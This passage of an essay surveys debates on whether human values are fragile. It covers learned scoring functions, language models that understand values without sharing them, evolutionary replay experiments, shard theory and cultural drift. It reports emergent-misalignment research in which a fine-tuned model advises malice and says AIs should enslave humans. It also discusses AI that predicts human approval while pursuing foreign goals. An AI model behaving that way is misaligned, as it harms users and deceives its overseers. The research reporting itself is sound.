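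Grace and Soares could both be right. Learned errors may be rare and mostly small, as Grace expects, but a strong optimiser would still find the exceptions, as one found the crash in the railway example with a million settings.

One participant in the discussion, considering how hard a trained agent would search, suggested that it might plan the way some image generators work. These combine a model of what realistic pictures look like with a classifier, which sorts pictures into categories and is used to steer the output towards the requested subject. A planner could similarly combine a model of which futures are realistic with a learned model of which are good. His opponent agreed that staying close to familiar pictures prevents nightmarish results, but said that it makes the results more typical at the expense of quality. He said the method works for faces because the training data is full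 of them, and predicted that it would struggle to produce a decent face if the underlying model had been trained without any. An excellent future may be equally unlike the training data, in which case a planner that stays close to that data will miss it.

Alex Turner questioned whether agents search for whatever most strongly triggers their own concepts. A person may want a loving relationship without seeking the most extreme match to their concept of one. Another commenter suspected that an image designed to excite a person's face-detecting circuits as much as possible would look monstrous too. If so, people have flawed scoring functions but manage reasonably well because they rarely push them to extremes. This is encouraging about agents that choose as people do, but not about an agent that maximises a learned score.

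In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith points out that image classifiers sort images in somewhat non-human ways, which is why adversarial examples fool them, but that they may still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training data. He thinks AIs with strange motivations might be safe in the same way, but he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on this with AIs that are smarter than people.

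Faces are also unusually easy to check. Almost anyone can see that a picture of a face has no nose, but people can be badly wrong about whether a plan will lead to a good world. If human judges reward plans that merely look good, the system can learn their mistakes perfectly. More data of the same kind would reduce the part of Grace's d that comes from having too few examples, but it wouldn't remove this error.

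### Understanding values and being moved by them

A con artist may understand exactly what her victim loves and fears, and use that knowledge to rob him. She knows his values but doesn't share them. People made the same distinction between knowing human values and sharing them when language models began to give sensible answers to moral questions.

In a fable by Yudkowsky, a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building. The genie is a machine that increases her distance from the building's centre, so it may throw her out instead of carrying her to safety. The wish left out her health, among other things. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, usually did what people meant and not just what they literally asked for.

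Barnett separated the task of specifying a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would from the task of getting an AI to pursue high ratings. He argued that MIRI had expected both to be hard. He thought that by 2023 GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first, because its answers about whether an outcome was good were about as reasonable as an average person's. Barnett stressed that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cared about human values. He also rejected the popular story that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them.

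Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting anything in particular into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get wrong. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful parts but don't bring the machine closer to working. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had mostly responded to a claim Barnett hadn't made.

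Their readers tried to find the remaining disagreement. One suggested that a very short program can now point to human values, because it can query a language model about what is good. A sceptic said that a program could equally well phone a stranger and ask, which nobody would call progress. Others thought the comparison unfair, since a stranger lacks context and can't keep up with a fast machine, while a language model built into the system might have the context and keep up. But if the system maximises the language model's ratings, Soares's question about faces applies again, because the system will look for whichever outcome the model rates highest, even if that rating is far too high.

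Barnett's argument weakens one part of the 2009 case. The complexity of human values was alarming largely because no one could write them all down, and training a model removes much of the need to do so. The argument does less to answer the claim that the future needs a goal system with values inherited from ours, because a system can describe those values accurately without acting on them, as the con artist does.

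Another argument for expecting an AI's understanding to improve faster than its motives is that false beliefs about chemistry, for example, will lead to failed predictions, and the flawed reasoning behind those beliefs will probably cause trouble elsewhere. But an AI that places no value on human welfare can be just as good at chemistry as one that does. Another commenter added that a more knowledgeable system finds every goal easier to represent, including bad ones. Better understanding therefore makes the right goal more likely only if it makes that goal easier to learn compared with its rivals.

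In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model has preferences or only predicts them. Turner asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences. He argued that if developers can train a model to flatter people less, this is some evidence that they can also influence its motivations. Critics replied that a language model only outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, and that the concept of wanting may not apply to it. Behaviour alone may not show which view is right, because a system that cares about people and one that is good at imitating someone who cares could give the same answers for a long time.

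Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that sharing some human motives would be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a superintelligence that has its own version of curiosity but pursues it without consciousness. It might also preserve humanity in an edited form that it prefers, just as human conservationists might edit disease-carrying mosquitoes out of nature. They expect training to leave a few human-like drives among many foreign ones, whereas Grace expects it to reproduce nearly all human drives with small errors.

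### Rerunning the process that forms values

Developers can repeat an AI's training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with human history. They know the starting conditions exactly: the data, its order, and how quickly the model adjusts to it. If changing the data also changes the model's behaviour on unrelated questions, the training process was sensitive to that change.

For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It said that AIs should enslave humans and gave malicious advice. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, meaning that they conflicted with human values. Almost none of the original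 model's answers were. The effect also appeared in other models, though it was weaker in most of them.

In a comparison experiment, a model trained to write insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class did not become broadly misaligned. So the harmful code alone doesn't explain the effect. Training on it seems to have changed the model's general character only when writing it meant deceiving the user.

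This comparison makes it harder to define a simple measure of distance between processes. The datasets contained similar code and differed mainly in the reason for writing it, but they had very different effects. Counting the altered examples or words would not have predicted this. A small dataset can contain a lot of information about what sort of assistant the model is supposed to be.

One narrow change moved many kinds of the fine-tuned model's behaviour in the same bad direction, which also fits neither of the pictures that Grace contrasted. The model hadn't lost one value while keeping the rest, as Yudkowsky's three minds do, or acquired many small, unrelated errors, like a slightly wrong face. In the earlier model where value is a product of several factors, a common cause made good outcomes more likely because the factors succeeded or failed together, but here the common cause made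 them fail together.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined the training procedure, the model's state before fine-tuning and the data as possible influences on how far the damage spreads. They describe the damage as broad but uneven, since a model may answer badly on some questions and well on others.

For one narrow fine-tuning task, researchers varied the learning schedule, which sets how strongly the model adjusts at each stage of training, to see whether the model could learn the task equally well while staying better aligned. They found no strong example of this. Runs that fitted the training data as well as or better than the others weren't clearly better aligned on unrelated questions. The bad outcome was therefore fairly stable under changes to the schedule, but a search on one task can't rule out a better schedule that nobody tried.

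The effects of the narrow fine-tuning also depended partly on what the model had already learned. Before the fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text) on the evaluation questions. They could use these to predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterward.

A comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning found moderately to highly similar changes on the training examples and on unrelated evaluation questions. This suggests that fine-tuning shifted something the model uses in both settings, which would explain why training on one narrow task affected so many other topics.

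These experiments show that changing a value-forming process can have effects far outside the altered data, but they don't show how much of the future's value would be lost. They measure answers to questions, while the loss also depends on what the system would do with power. Even the 20% figure could describe two different kinds of system. One has a 20% chance of making each decision badly. The other has a 20% chance of being bad throughout and is otherwise good throughout. Sampling one answer from each of many copies would give the same rate for both. But if the first system's errors are independent, it has only about an 11% chance of making ten decisions without a bad one, while the second has an 80% chance.

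### From training runs to human histories

Language models can produce a wide range of human-like judgements, and Betley and colleagues found that one narrow lesson shifted many of them together. A process that forms values can therefore link values that look unrelated. This weakens the argument that a small change in upbringing or culture could shift only a few human values because they are so varied and have so many separate supports. Experiments on language models can't show whether human upbringing has similar links.

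The perturbations aren't typical either. Betley and colleagues chose data in which an assistant repeatedly deceives the person it is meant to help. The results are poor evidence about milder changes, such as a slightly stricter upbringing or a religion that spread from another city. To estimate process fragility for culture, one would want to sample the changes that societies undergo, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. People who behave badly also keep learning from the objections of parents, friends and strangers, and a short fine-tuning run has no equivalent.

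The comparison with evolution is weaker still. Natural selection favoured creatures that left more descendants, but those creatures had no concept of reproductive fitness for selection to turn into a motive. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before fine-tuning, so it already has concepts such as honesty and cruelty that fine-tuning can act on. This could make good values easier to instil than the analogy with evolution suggests. It could also make certain bad values easy to trigger, because human writing contains many villains.

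Training many models from scratch on slightly different data and comparing what they come to favour would be closer to replaying history. If they all ended up with similar values, that would be evidence that this kind of training is robust. But the models would still have learned from text written by one species with one evolutionary past, so their agreement couldn't show that a different evolutionary past would have produced the same values.

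## Would a different evolutionary history have produced values like ours?

In an early comment on *Value is Fragile*, Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky, said that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the essay's conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or thought that good values became unlikely only at the stage after ours. If human values weren't a lucky accident, the unguided process that produced them might produce good values again.

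Yudkowsky replied that he had discussed this in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), a dialogue about how natural selection, which is indifferent to suffering, could have produced creatures capable of love. One speaker says that mothers love their children because the children carry their genes, and that hunter-gatherers with loyal friends did better because they dealt with the same people again and again. To account for Gandhi, the speaker adds that people also argued about what the group should do, and that a creature that already feels some empathy and responds to general moral arguments may conclude that it is wrong to hurt anyone.

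The other speaker still finds it amazing that such a cruel process led to something so beautiful. The reply is that beauty and altruism seem special to us because evolution gave us minds that value them, so we see the path that led to them as fortunate. According to the dialogue, we can call the origin of love a "moral miracle", but only by the standards of the morality that evolution produced.

This explains why we approve of our own values, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson. It isn't luck that people understand their native language, but how many other languages they can follow is still a matter of fact. A Norwegian will understand a good deal of Swedish but no Mandarin. Similarly, we can ask what share of other evolutionary histories would have led to values that score well by present human values, and the answer could be nearly all or nearly none.

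Our own history doesn't settle whether a different one would have produced similar values. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by Nick Bostrom, discusses the optimistic view that evolution reliably leads from simple replicators to intelligent life. Bostrom argued that our history gives this view no support unless we examine it in much more detail. Observers exist only where intelligent life arose, so we would expect to see a history like ours even if the view were false. A similar problem applies to values, since most observers would probably approve of the values their own history had produced.

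### Aliens and paperclips

In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky estimated how likely a naturally evolved alien species would be to share three human traits. For comparison, he gave estimates for a paperclip maximiser that arose from self-improving code or careless programming.

| Trait | Evolved alien species | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Human-style boredom, with its desire for a steady supply of novelty | Medium | Low |
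| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

He thought aliens would probably have something like pleasure and pain because natural selection is more likely to produce learning from reward than planning from consequences. Human-style boredom depends partly on the common tendency of nervous systems to get used to repeated experiences, and partly on how people turn this into a moral value. He called this kind of boredom fragile but not impossible. One reader complained that the estimates lacked supporting arguments and saw no reason to care whether our distant descendants had a sense of humour.

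The traits don't matter equally. Yudkowsky considered sympathy, boredom and consciousness the most important qualities, but of those three, the estimates include only boredom. A creature could have a signal that works like pain, making it avoid whatever it has just done, without feeling anything. So even a high probability of pleasure and pain doesn't tell us how probable consciousness is.

Suppose "medium" means 50%. If a future without boredom is worth nothing, as Yudkowsky claimed, then replacing humanity with a random evolved species would lose at least half the attainable value on average. If such a future is worth half as much as one with boredom, the loss from lacking boredom falls to a quarter. But starting again on another planet is about the largest possible change to evolution. Process fragility concerns small changes, such as a slightly wetter climate in Africa while early humans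 were evolving. Those humans would already have had most of the nervous system that produces boredom, so they should be much more likely than aliens to have it.

### The argument from competition

Phil Goetz, another commenter, was more optimistic about evolved minds, at least while they have to compete. He accepted most of what Yudkowsky literally wrote, but thought it applied fully only if a single AI gained power so quickly that it never had rivals. Yudkowsky had argued that a successful agent could stop exploring once it found its best option. Goetz thought this showed that a mind could lose its boredom if it had no competitors, but not that such a mind would survive competition.

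Goetz suggested counting how many evolved minds dislike boredom. Parrots, dogs, cats and people suffer when they have nothing to do, but spiders, sea urchins, molluscs and most fish seem not to mind. Animals that don't get bored tend to be small, with small brains, short lives, many offspring and a narrow range of habitats. Such a species can adapt when most of its young die and those that happen to fit survive. Animals with long lives and few offspring have to learn if their environment changes, and Goetz thought constant learning required boredom.

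Goetz argued that evolved minds are a small part of all possible minds, that those that evolved in competition with others are a smaller part, and that those that could dominate humanity are an even smaller part. He compared this last group with the value systems people might produce if they tried to list humanity's final values and program them into a machine designed never to change them. He estimated that the share with values we don't find repugnant would be much larger among the evolved minds than among the programmed value systems. He therefore recommended studying the conditions that produce curiosity, consciousness and affection, and trying to keep the future within those conditions.

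Even if Goetz is right about this comparison, most evolved minds could still be bad. If one in a thousand evolved minds were acceptable, compared with one in a million hand-written value systems, evolution would succeed a thousand times as often but still almost always fail. Not being repugnant is also a weak standard, because on the fussy moral views described earlier, a future could easily meet it and still lose nearly all its attainable value.

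His way of counting is still an improvement. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky's claim about the "vast majority" of possible minds ignored how often evolution would produce each one. If two mutations are equally likely to arise but one always drives out the other, the one that survives should get far more weight, and process loss needs the same kind of weighting.

### Useful exploration or a love of novelty?

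Goetz's argument depends on selection producing a desire for novelty that persists even when novelty isn't useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal's feeding place yields 10 units of food a day. If the animal spends a day searching, it eats nothing that day and has a 5% chance of finding a place that yields 12. On average, the search gains 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 units for each day the animal has left, so it is worthwhile only if the animal will live more than 100 days. This fits Goetz's link between long lives and learning. But if no place yields more than 12, an animal that has found one yielding 12 gains nothing by searching further unless feeding places run out or change.

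Selection favours exploration only while it is useful, as Yudkowsky said, but an animal may come to value exploration for its own sake. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that cared only about passing on their genes and wouldn't eat sweets if sweets made them less likely to reproduce. Natural selection instead gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness, partly because minds that plan so well are hard to build, and we still have that taste now that sweets are easy to get.

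Boredom probably has a similar origin. An animal can't calculate how many days of searching are worthwhile, but it can find sameness unpleasant. One commenter added that a mutation making a mind keep exploring may be more likely than one making it explore for a while and then stop.

This helps Goetz's case, because a species that needed to explore might well come to love novelty for its own sake. But its idea of novelty could be very different from ours. Like Yudkowsky's imagined aliens, it might be satisfied with slight changes of colour, as long as it also kept finding food.

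Goetz's forecast also depends on competition continuing. Birds on islands without predators often lose the ability to fly, and fish in dark caves lose their eyes. A love of novelty could disappear in the same way once it stopped being useful. But a species that understood its own mind might deliberately preserve its values, including this one, for the same reason that Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

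Continued competition isn't clearly safe either. Bostrom warned that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, this would not be strong evidence that the good trend will continue. Competition may have favoured curiosity and affection among our ancestors, but under new conditions it could favour minds that never rest and care for nobody.

### Replaying evolution in a flask

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that if we could replay the history of life a million times, nothing like *Homo sapiens* would be likely to evolve again. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thought that life could take many routes but that its "destinations are limited", according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* gives the example of the rotating tails that many microbes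 use to swim, which evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould sometimes described his replay of evolution as starting from identical conditions and sometimes as starting with something slightly changed. Process fragility is about slight changes, but replays from identical conditions matter too, because if they already lead to different values, we can't blame a slight change for all the loss that follows it.

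Richard Lenski began the best-known replay experiment in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. According to *The Forever Experiment*, he chose twelve because his machine for swirling the flasks couldn't handle any more. The bacteria live on a limited supply of glucose. Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can restart evolution from earlier points. The experiment has now passed 80,000 generations.

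The populations changed in many of the same ways. Blount and colleagues report that every population evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness, which in this experiment means how well it competes. Many of the helpful mutations occurred in the same genes, though rarely at exactly the same place.

The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't live on when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, bacteria in one population began to use it, and their numbers increased several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the other eleven populations still couldn't use citrate this way after 30 years.

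The ability to use citrate might have come from a single extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out which, Blount, Borland and Lenski revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again thousands of times (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, 2008). They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among the descendants of 60 early clones, according to results quoted in The Panda's Thumb (*Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli*, 2008). The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 onwards, so an earlier change had probably made it possible.

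Timing also mattered. Leon and colleagues found that using citrate would have slightly helped the original ancestor, but mutants with this ability could not have competed with bacteria rapidly adapting to glucose. As that adaptation progressed, using citrate became harmful, and it became slightly helpful again only after further mutations.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that the ability to use citrate depended on a special history. When they gave another strain of *E. coli* only citrate to live on, bacteria that could use it appeared within 12 to 100 generations. They also repeated Lenski's procedure but moved the bacteria to fresh liquid weekly instead of daily, and citrate users appeared after one or two weeks. They think Lenski's bacteria took so long because selection for using citrate was intermittent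 and his strain had a defective gene. They acknowledge that Lenski and others consider these experiments irrelevant to what happened in the original flasks.

If Minnich and Hovde are right, the ability is highly repeatable under strong selection. But they also think all twelve populations would probably have acquired it quickly if Lenski had used the other strain. On their account, then, a defective gene helped prevent eleven populations from acquiring a very useful ability for decades, which would still be a large effect from a small difference at the start.

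Selection can also erase differences left by separate histories. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and replaced their glucose with another sugar, maltose. The populations had adapted to glucose in different ways, so their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first. After 1,000 generations on maltose, their fitness was much more similar.

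Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies and found that populations often reach similar fitness through different genetic changes. Populations that are equally fit where they evolved may perform differently under other conditions.

A pattern like the one in bacteria would be worrying in the evolution of minds, because two histories might produce creatures that behave alike in small hunter-gatherer groups but want very different things once they can rebuild a galaxy. A critic of Alex Turner raised this possibility in an online discussion about how values form. He suspected many sets of values could do about equally well under human conditions, even though maximising one would score very badly by the others.

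The review by Blount and colleagues is more encouraging about small changes. Closely related populations tend to evolve in similar ways, while distant relatives more often evolve different solutions to the same problem. For example, woodpeckers use their beaks to get grubs out of dead wood, but the aye-aye, a lemur, uses a long, thin finger. A slightly altered human lineage should therefore resemble ours much more closely than an alien species would.

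### Play and company among distant animals

Goetz said that no minds on Earth evolved independently, because all intelligent animals have a common ancestor. But octopuses and people did evolve their large brains separately. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system.

Mather and Anderson (1999), in *Exploration, Play, and Habituation in Octopuses*, gave eight octopuses a floating bottle. Two repeatedly pushed it away with jets of water and let the tank's current bring it back, rather like a child bouncing a ball. Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bumble Bees Play?*, found that bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls without a food reward.

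The octopuses don't fit Goetz's account well because they are molluscs, which he listed among the animals that don't mind boredom. They also live only a few years and lay thousands of eggs, so by his criteria they shouldn't need to learn much. But they hunt varied prey in complicated surroundings, so the need to learn may matter more than a long life or few offspring.

Play in such distant lineages suggests that evolution could repeatedly produce a drive to try things out, but it is weaker evidence for a love of variety like ours. A bee that rolls a ball might be practising movements that help it handle flowers, and nobody knows whether it would prefer a new activity to a familiar one.

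Cooperation has also evolved many times. Ants, termites, honeybees and naked mole-rats independently evolved colonies in which most members help raise others' young instead of having their own. Vampire bats share blood with hungry companions, some of whom aren't relatives.

The treatment of outsiders seems less stable, even among closely related species. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated roughly one to two million years ago, but chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups far more often than bonobos do. Bonobos from different groups sometimes feed and groom together. With a somewhat different food supply or mating system, our ancestors might have become more hostile to strangers or more tolerant of them. These two apes are therefore probably a better guide than imagined aliens to how small changes in human evolution would have affected our values.

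### Darwin's bees

Charles Darwin expected any social animal with human intelligence to develop a sense of right and wrong, but not necessarily ours. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that if people were raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of stopping them.

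The philosopher Sharon Street used similar examples in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only because it helped the community.

Street argued against moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. According to Dale and Saad's (2024) summary in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, natural selection strongly influenced our values, but there is no reason to think that knowing independent moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. It would therefore be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched those truths. Street concluded that moral truths depend on our attitudes, so a different evolutionary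 history could have produced different attitudes and different moral truths.

Street's argument makes it harder to use the values people hold on reflection as the reference values, because we would have to say whose reflection counts. Bee-people who reflected carefully, for example, might end up with a more consistent defence of killing their brothers.

These examples show that very different values are conceivable, but not that they were likely. Turning an ape into a lion or a bee is also a very large change. Darwin's example is still useful because it distinguishes having a conscience from having one like ours.

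Evidence from other animals suggests that learning from reward and punishment is the most likely of these traits to evolve again. Curiosity in animals that have to learn, attachment to offspring in species that care for them, and cooperation with companions also seem fairly likely to recur. A sense of right and wrong may often accompany intelligence and social life, but humans are the only clear example. The content of moral rules, the treatment of strangers, humour, and particular tastes in music seem much more accidental. It is worrying that the treatment of strangers may be accidental, because sympathy limited to one's own group could lead to a much worse future.

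### How experience turns rewards into values

Evolution gives people brains that develop values through experience, so the effects of changing evolution also depend on how people learn. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward an account of this learning, called shard theory, in 2022. AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, described it in a 2023 episode with Pope as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

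CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, uses the example of a friend's smile to explain the theory. The smile activates reward circuits in a person's brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many similar experiences, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations, such as when they could spend time with a friend.

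On this view, fairly simple reward circuits can produce complex values because shards form in many different situations and have to compromise with each other. Turner concluded that the process was "not that fragile". He asked his reader to imagine growing up with the rewards from small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped. He expected the original and swapped versions of the reader to get along mostly fine and to agree on a future with rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another.

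Turner agreed that most evolutionary processes would not produce human values. He claimed only that the development of values from human reward circuits is fairly robust. Process fragility could therefore be high in evolution but low in the development that follows.

His spider example also changes a preference that few people would consider critical, but other changes to the same system could be much more harmful. People with strong psychopathic traits often respond weakly to others' fear and distress from childhood, and many grow up with little concern for the people they hurt. Other children in the same families and schools usually develop such concern. Researchers don't fully understand the causes, but this suggests that ordinary experience can't always make up for a missing emotional response.

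The critic who had worried about rerunning evolution asked Turner which parts of the human process one could safely simplify or leave out, and how anyone would know. Turner replied that a correct theory would identify the important parts. He thought these were the shards' relative bargaining strengths and their tendency to preserve themselves by influencing what the person experiences next. He admitted that this didn't explain how to tell whether the theory was correct.

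The critic also worried that differences between two similar groups could grow because people shape the environments in which they live and learn. If Turner is right that shards tend to preserve themselves, this could make the problem worse, because the tendency would protect any harmful differences that had already developed as well as protecting good values from drift.

Pope also defended robustness by arguing that people have a range of values whose influence varies with the situation, rather than a single set of "true" values that another mind either matches or misses. On this view, two minds' values can overlap to different degrees, so a small mismatch would not make the future worthless.

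Another commenter objected that values vary in many dimensions, so being slightly wrong in each could leave almost no overlap. For example, if two minds overlap by 90% in each of 100 independent dimensions, their total overlap is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Pope agreed that this made the problem harder but thought partial overlap was still easier than an exact match. If a few reward circuits influence many values, the dimensions may not be independent. This could make a large overlap more likely, but altering one circuit could also change many values at once.

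Pope and the commenter also disagreed about whether human moral reasoning was an accident of evolution. Pope thought that any system that can learn values would need a way to extend them to new situations and resolve conflicts between them, and that this process would probably resemble human moral philosophy. If he is right, other systems that learn values could readily develop part of what Yudkowsky called metamorals. The commenter thought that human moral reasoning depends on evolved social instincts, including instincts to follow and to resist norms, so learning alone would not produce it.

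*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) draws heavily on shard theory but gives language a larger role. It proposes that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language, which the brain then connects to simpler reward signals. The essay is openly speculative, but if it is right, the words and stories children hear could affect their values more than a small change to their reward circuits would.

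## How much do cultural changes alter what people value?

If words and stories shape people's values as strongly as reward circuits do, those values could change greatly without any further evolution. Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky in 2009 whether human-like values were a lucky accident, and he returned to the subject when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson argued that their reasons for fearing AI would apply just as well to our own descendants.

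### An argument that proves too much

Hanson summarised the book's case as follows. Even if we know that natural selection or training produced a mind, we know little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that evolution would produce creatures who like ice cream and sex with contraception. We therefore can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. Few possible minds have joy or anything else of value, so training is also unlikely to produce one that does.

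Hanson objected that none of this is specific to AI, because selection and culture will change our descendants too. He divided those descendants into a small group, "us", and a much bigger group, "them". We can't predict what the bigger group will want, so by the same reasoning it will kill the smaller one, and we should stop any large, changed group from existing. But the reasoning also implies that neither group would be happy, so the killing would hardly matter. Hanson had already written, in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that their concerns depended little on how artificial our descendants will be.

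His argument combines content and process fragility. If small changes in values ruin the future, and any change in how values form has unpredictable results, then a few centuries of ordinary history should ruin the future too. People who find this absurd have to reject one of the premises, but others could accept the conclusion and worry about our descendants as well as AI.

One commenter on Hanson's post came close to accepting it, writing that most ways of banging iron together don't make a good engine, but it doesn't follow that every change to an engine's design will break it. Skilled engineers can change the blueprint safely, while random changes will surely ruin it. Similarly, people who love fun can deliberately make others who love it too, but they shouldn't rely on unguided change.

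This answers the charge that any change would be fatal, but it doesn't explain the history of culture. Most cultural change was neither designed nor random. Hanson thinks cultures spread mainly by lasting, growing and attracting imitators. Similarly, an engine could survive a lot of blind tinkering if people kept only the versions that ran. The weakness of this defence is that competition favours societies that last, whether or not life in them is good.

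Hanson also gave three reasons to doubt the book's case. He suspects that joy is common among minds. He thinks that a mind's past selection or training must be some guide to what it will want. And he doubts that people can influence an AI only at the beginning, since they might have a long time to react to its behaviour and reward what they like.

Hanson's optimism about joy is mostly a hunch. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases a recorded conversation in which Hanson told Katja Grace that customers might pay at least 5% more for AI assistants that have experiences. Grace thought people might prefer assistants that don't have them.

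When Grilo (2026) reposted *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on a forum, readers disagreed about whether the wants of evolved minds can be predicted. Falk Lieder argued that the taste for artificial sweeteners was predictable. Evolution gives animals ways to detect useful things such as sugar, but these detectors respond to only a few features, so a new substance with the same features will trigger them. Erich Grunewald replied that this might explain sweeteners but not poetry, chess or monasticism. His examples show that evolved minds can develop surprising wants, and that such wants need not be bad, at least by the standards of those who end up with them.

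Grilo supported Hanson's point about continuing influence with a passage by the philosopher Maarten Boudry. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by refusing to breed from aggressive ones, and AI companies also try to remove behaviour that their customers dislike. Such selection works only while the breeders stay in control and can recognise a dangerous animal. It also gives little reassurance about distant descendants, because we will not be there to reward or correct them.

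#### Faster change or further change?

Some people told Hanson that AI is different because its values could change faster. He answered that culture changes quickly too, and that he saw no reason to measure change by the calendar instead of by the events the creatures experience. If AIs lived through a century's worth of events in a year, a century's worth of change in their values would be normal by Hanson's measure. But people would have only a year to notice the change and object, so speed still matters for correcting mistakes.

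Shared biology is a stronger reply, because it limits how far human values can move. In the comments on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, one reader argued that bringing up children works because the structure of the brain constrains what they learn, so raising a very different kind of mind as if it were a child might not work at all. The reader also thought that histories of conflict hide how much people have in common, such as pleasure in music, stories and a child's laughter.

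Hanson doubts that the difference is so large, because he thinks culture makes people very pliable. Another commenter thinks both dangers are real. In this commenter's view, even if AIs came to share our values as well as other people do, society's values could still drift with no clear limit, and AI would make this happen much sooner.

Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept that descendants will change and still fear AI more. In a passage that Hanson quoted, they predicted that machines would have a psychology almost completely different from anything that humans evolved and then developed through culture. Their case depends on the size of that difference, so Hanson's objection is only as strong as the evidence that culture can change human values by a similar amount.

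### Have human values really changed?

When Grace asked Hanson this question, he said, in Lantz's paraphrase, that values had changed on gender, family, work, religion and almost anything else people care about. He believes that farming replaced foragers' values with farmers' values, and that growing wealth has partly reversed the change. In his view, people now accept hierarchy and obedience at work, as farmers did, but outside work they enjoy travel, art and more sexual freedom, as foragers did.

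Grace suspected that the changes were mostly in instrumental values, and that core values such as experiencing happiness had changed much less. For example, she wouldn't mind if her tastes in food changed, but she would want to keep valuing food that she likes. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also thought that people often can't tell which of their goals are fundamental. For example, they may not know whether they want profits so that others will like them, or want to be liked so that they can make profits.

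Hanson then asked how general a value has to be before its loss matters. Someone who loves a hip-hop song might accept losing it as long as hip-hop survives. They might accept losing hip-hop if music survives, and even losing music if people still enjoy something complex that requires skill. Hanson saw no principle for deciding where to stop.

How large a cultural change seems depends on what we count. A few generations can replace nearly all the songs people listen to, even though the enjoyment of music has changed very little in thousands of years. One way to choose what to count is to ask which losses would make the future much worse. By that test, a change in musical fashion is tiny, while a change in whose suffering people care about could be enormous.

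In another conversation that Lantz paraphrased, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, gave Hanson a different reply. He thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would see a lot of good in our world after a temporary shock, and on reflection would endorse most of our attitudes, including our rejection of slavery. If so, much of the change was an improvement by the standards of the people whose values it replaced.

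Hanson answered with a list of changes that ancient people might dislike. We no longer worship their gods, we talk back to authority, and we care more about romance than about duty to our families. Mowshowitz thought many old attitudes had a practical purpose, so someone who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons might stop if worship no longer brought benefits. Hanson doubted that people saw their attitudes to marriage, war or death as merely practical. He thought that argument rarely changes values and that people mostly go along with a changing world.

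Hanson suggested that people might come to approve of most strange futures if they had enough time to adapt. If he is right, an ancient Egyptian who eventually approved of our world might only have got used to it, which makes such approval harder to interpret.

### Shared rules with different priorities

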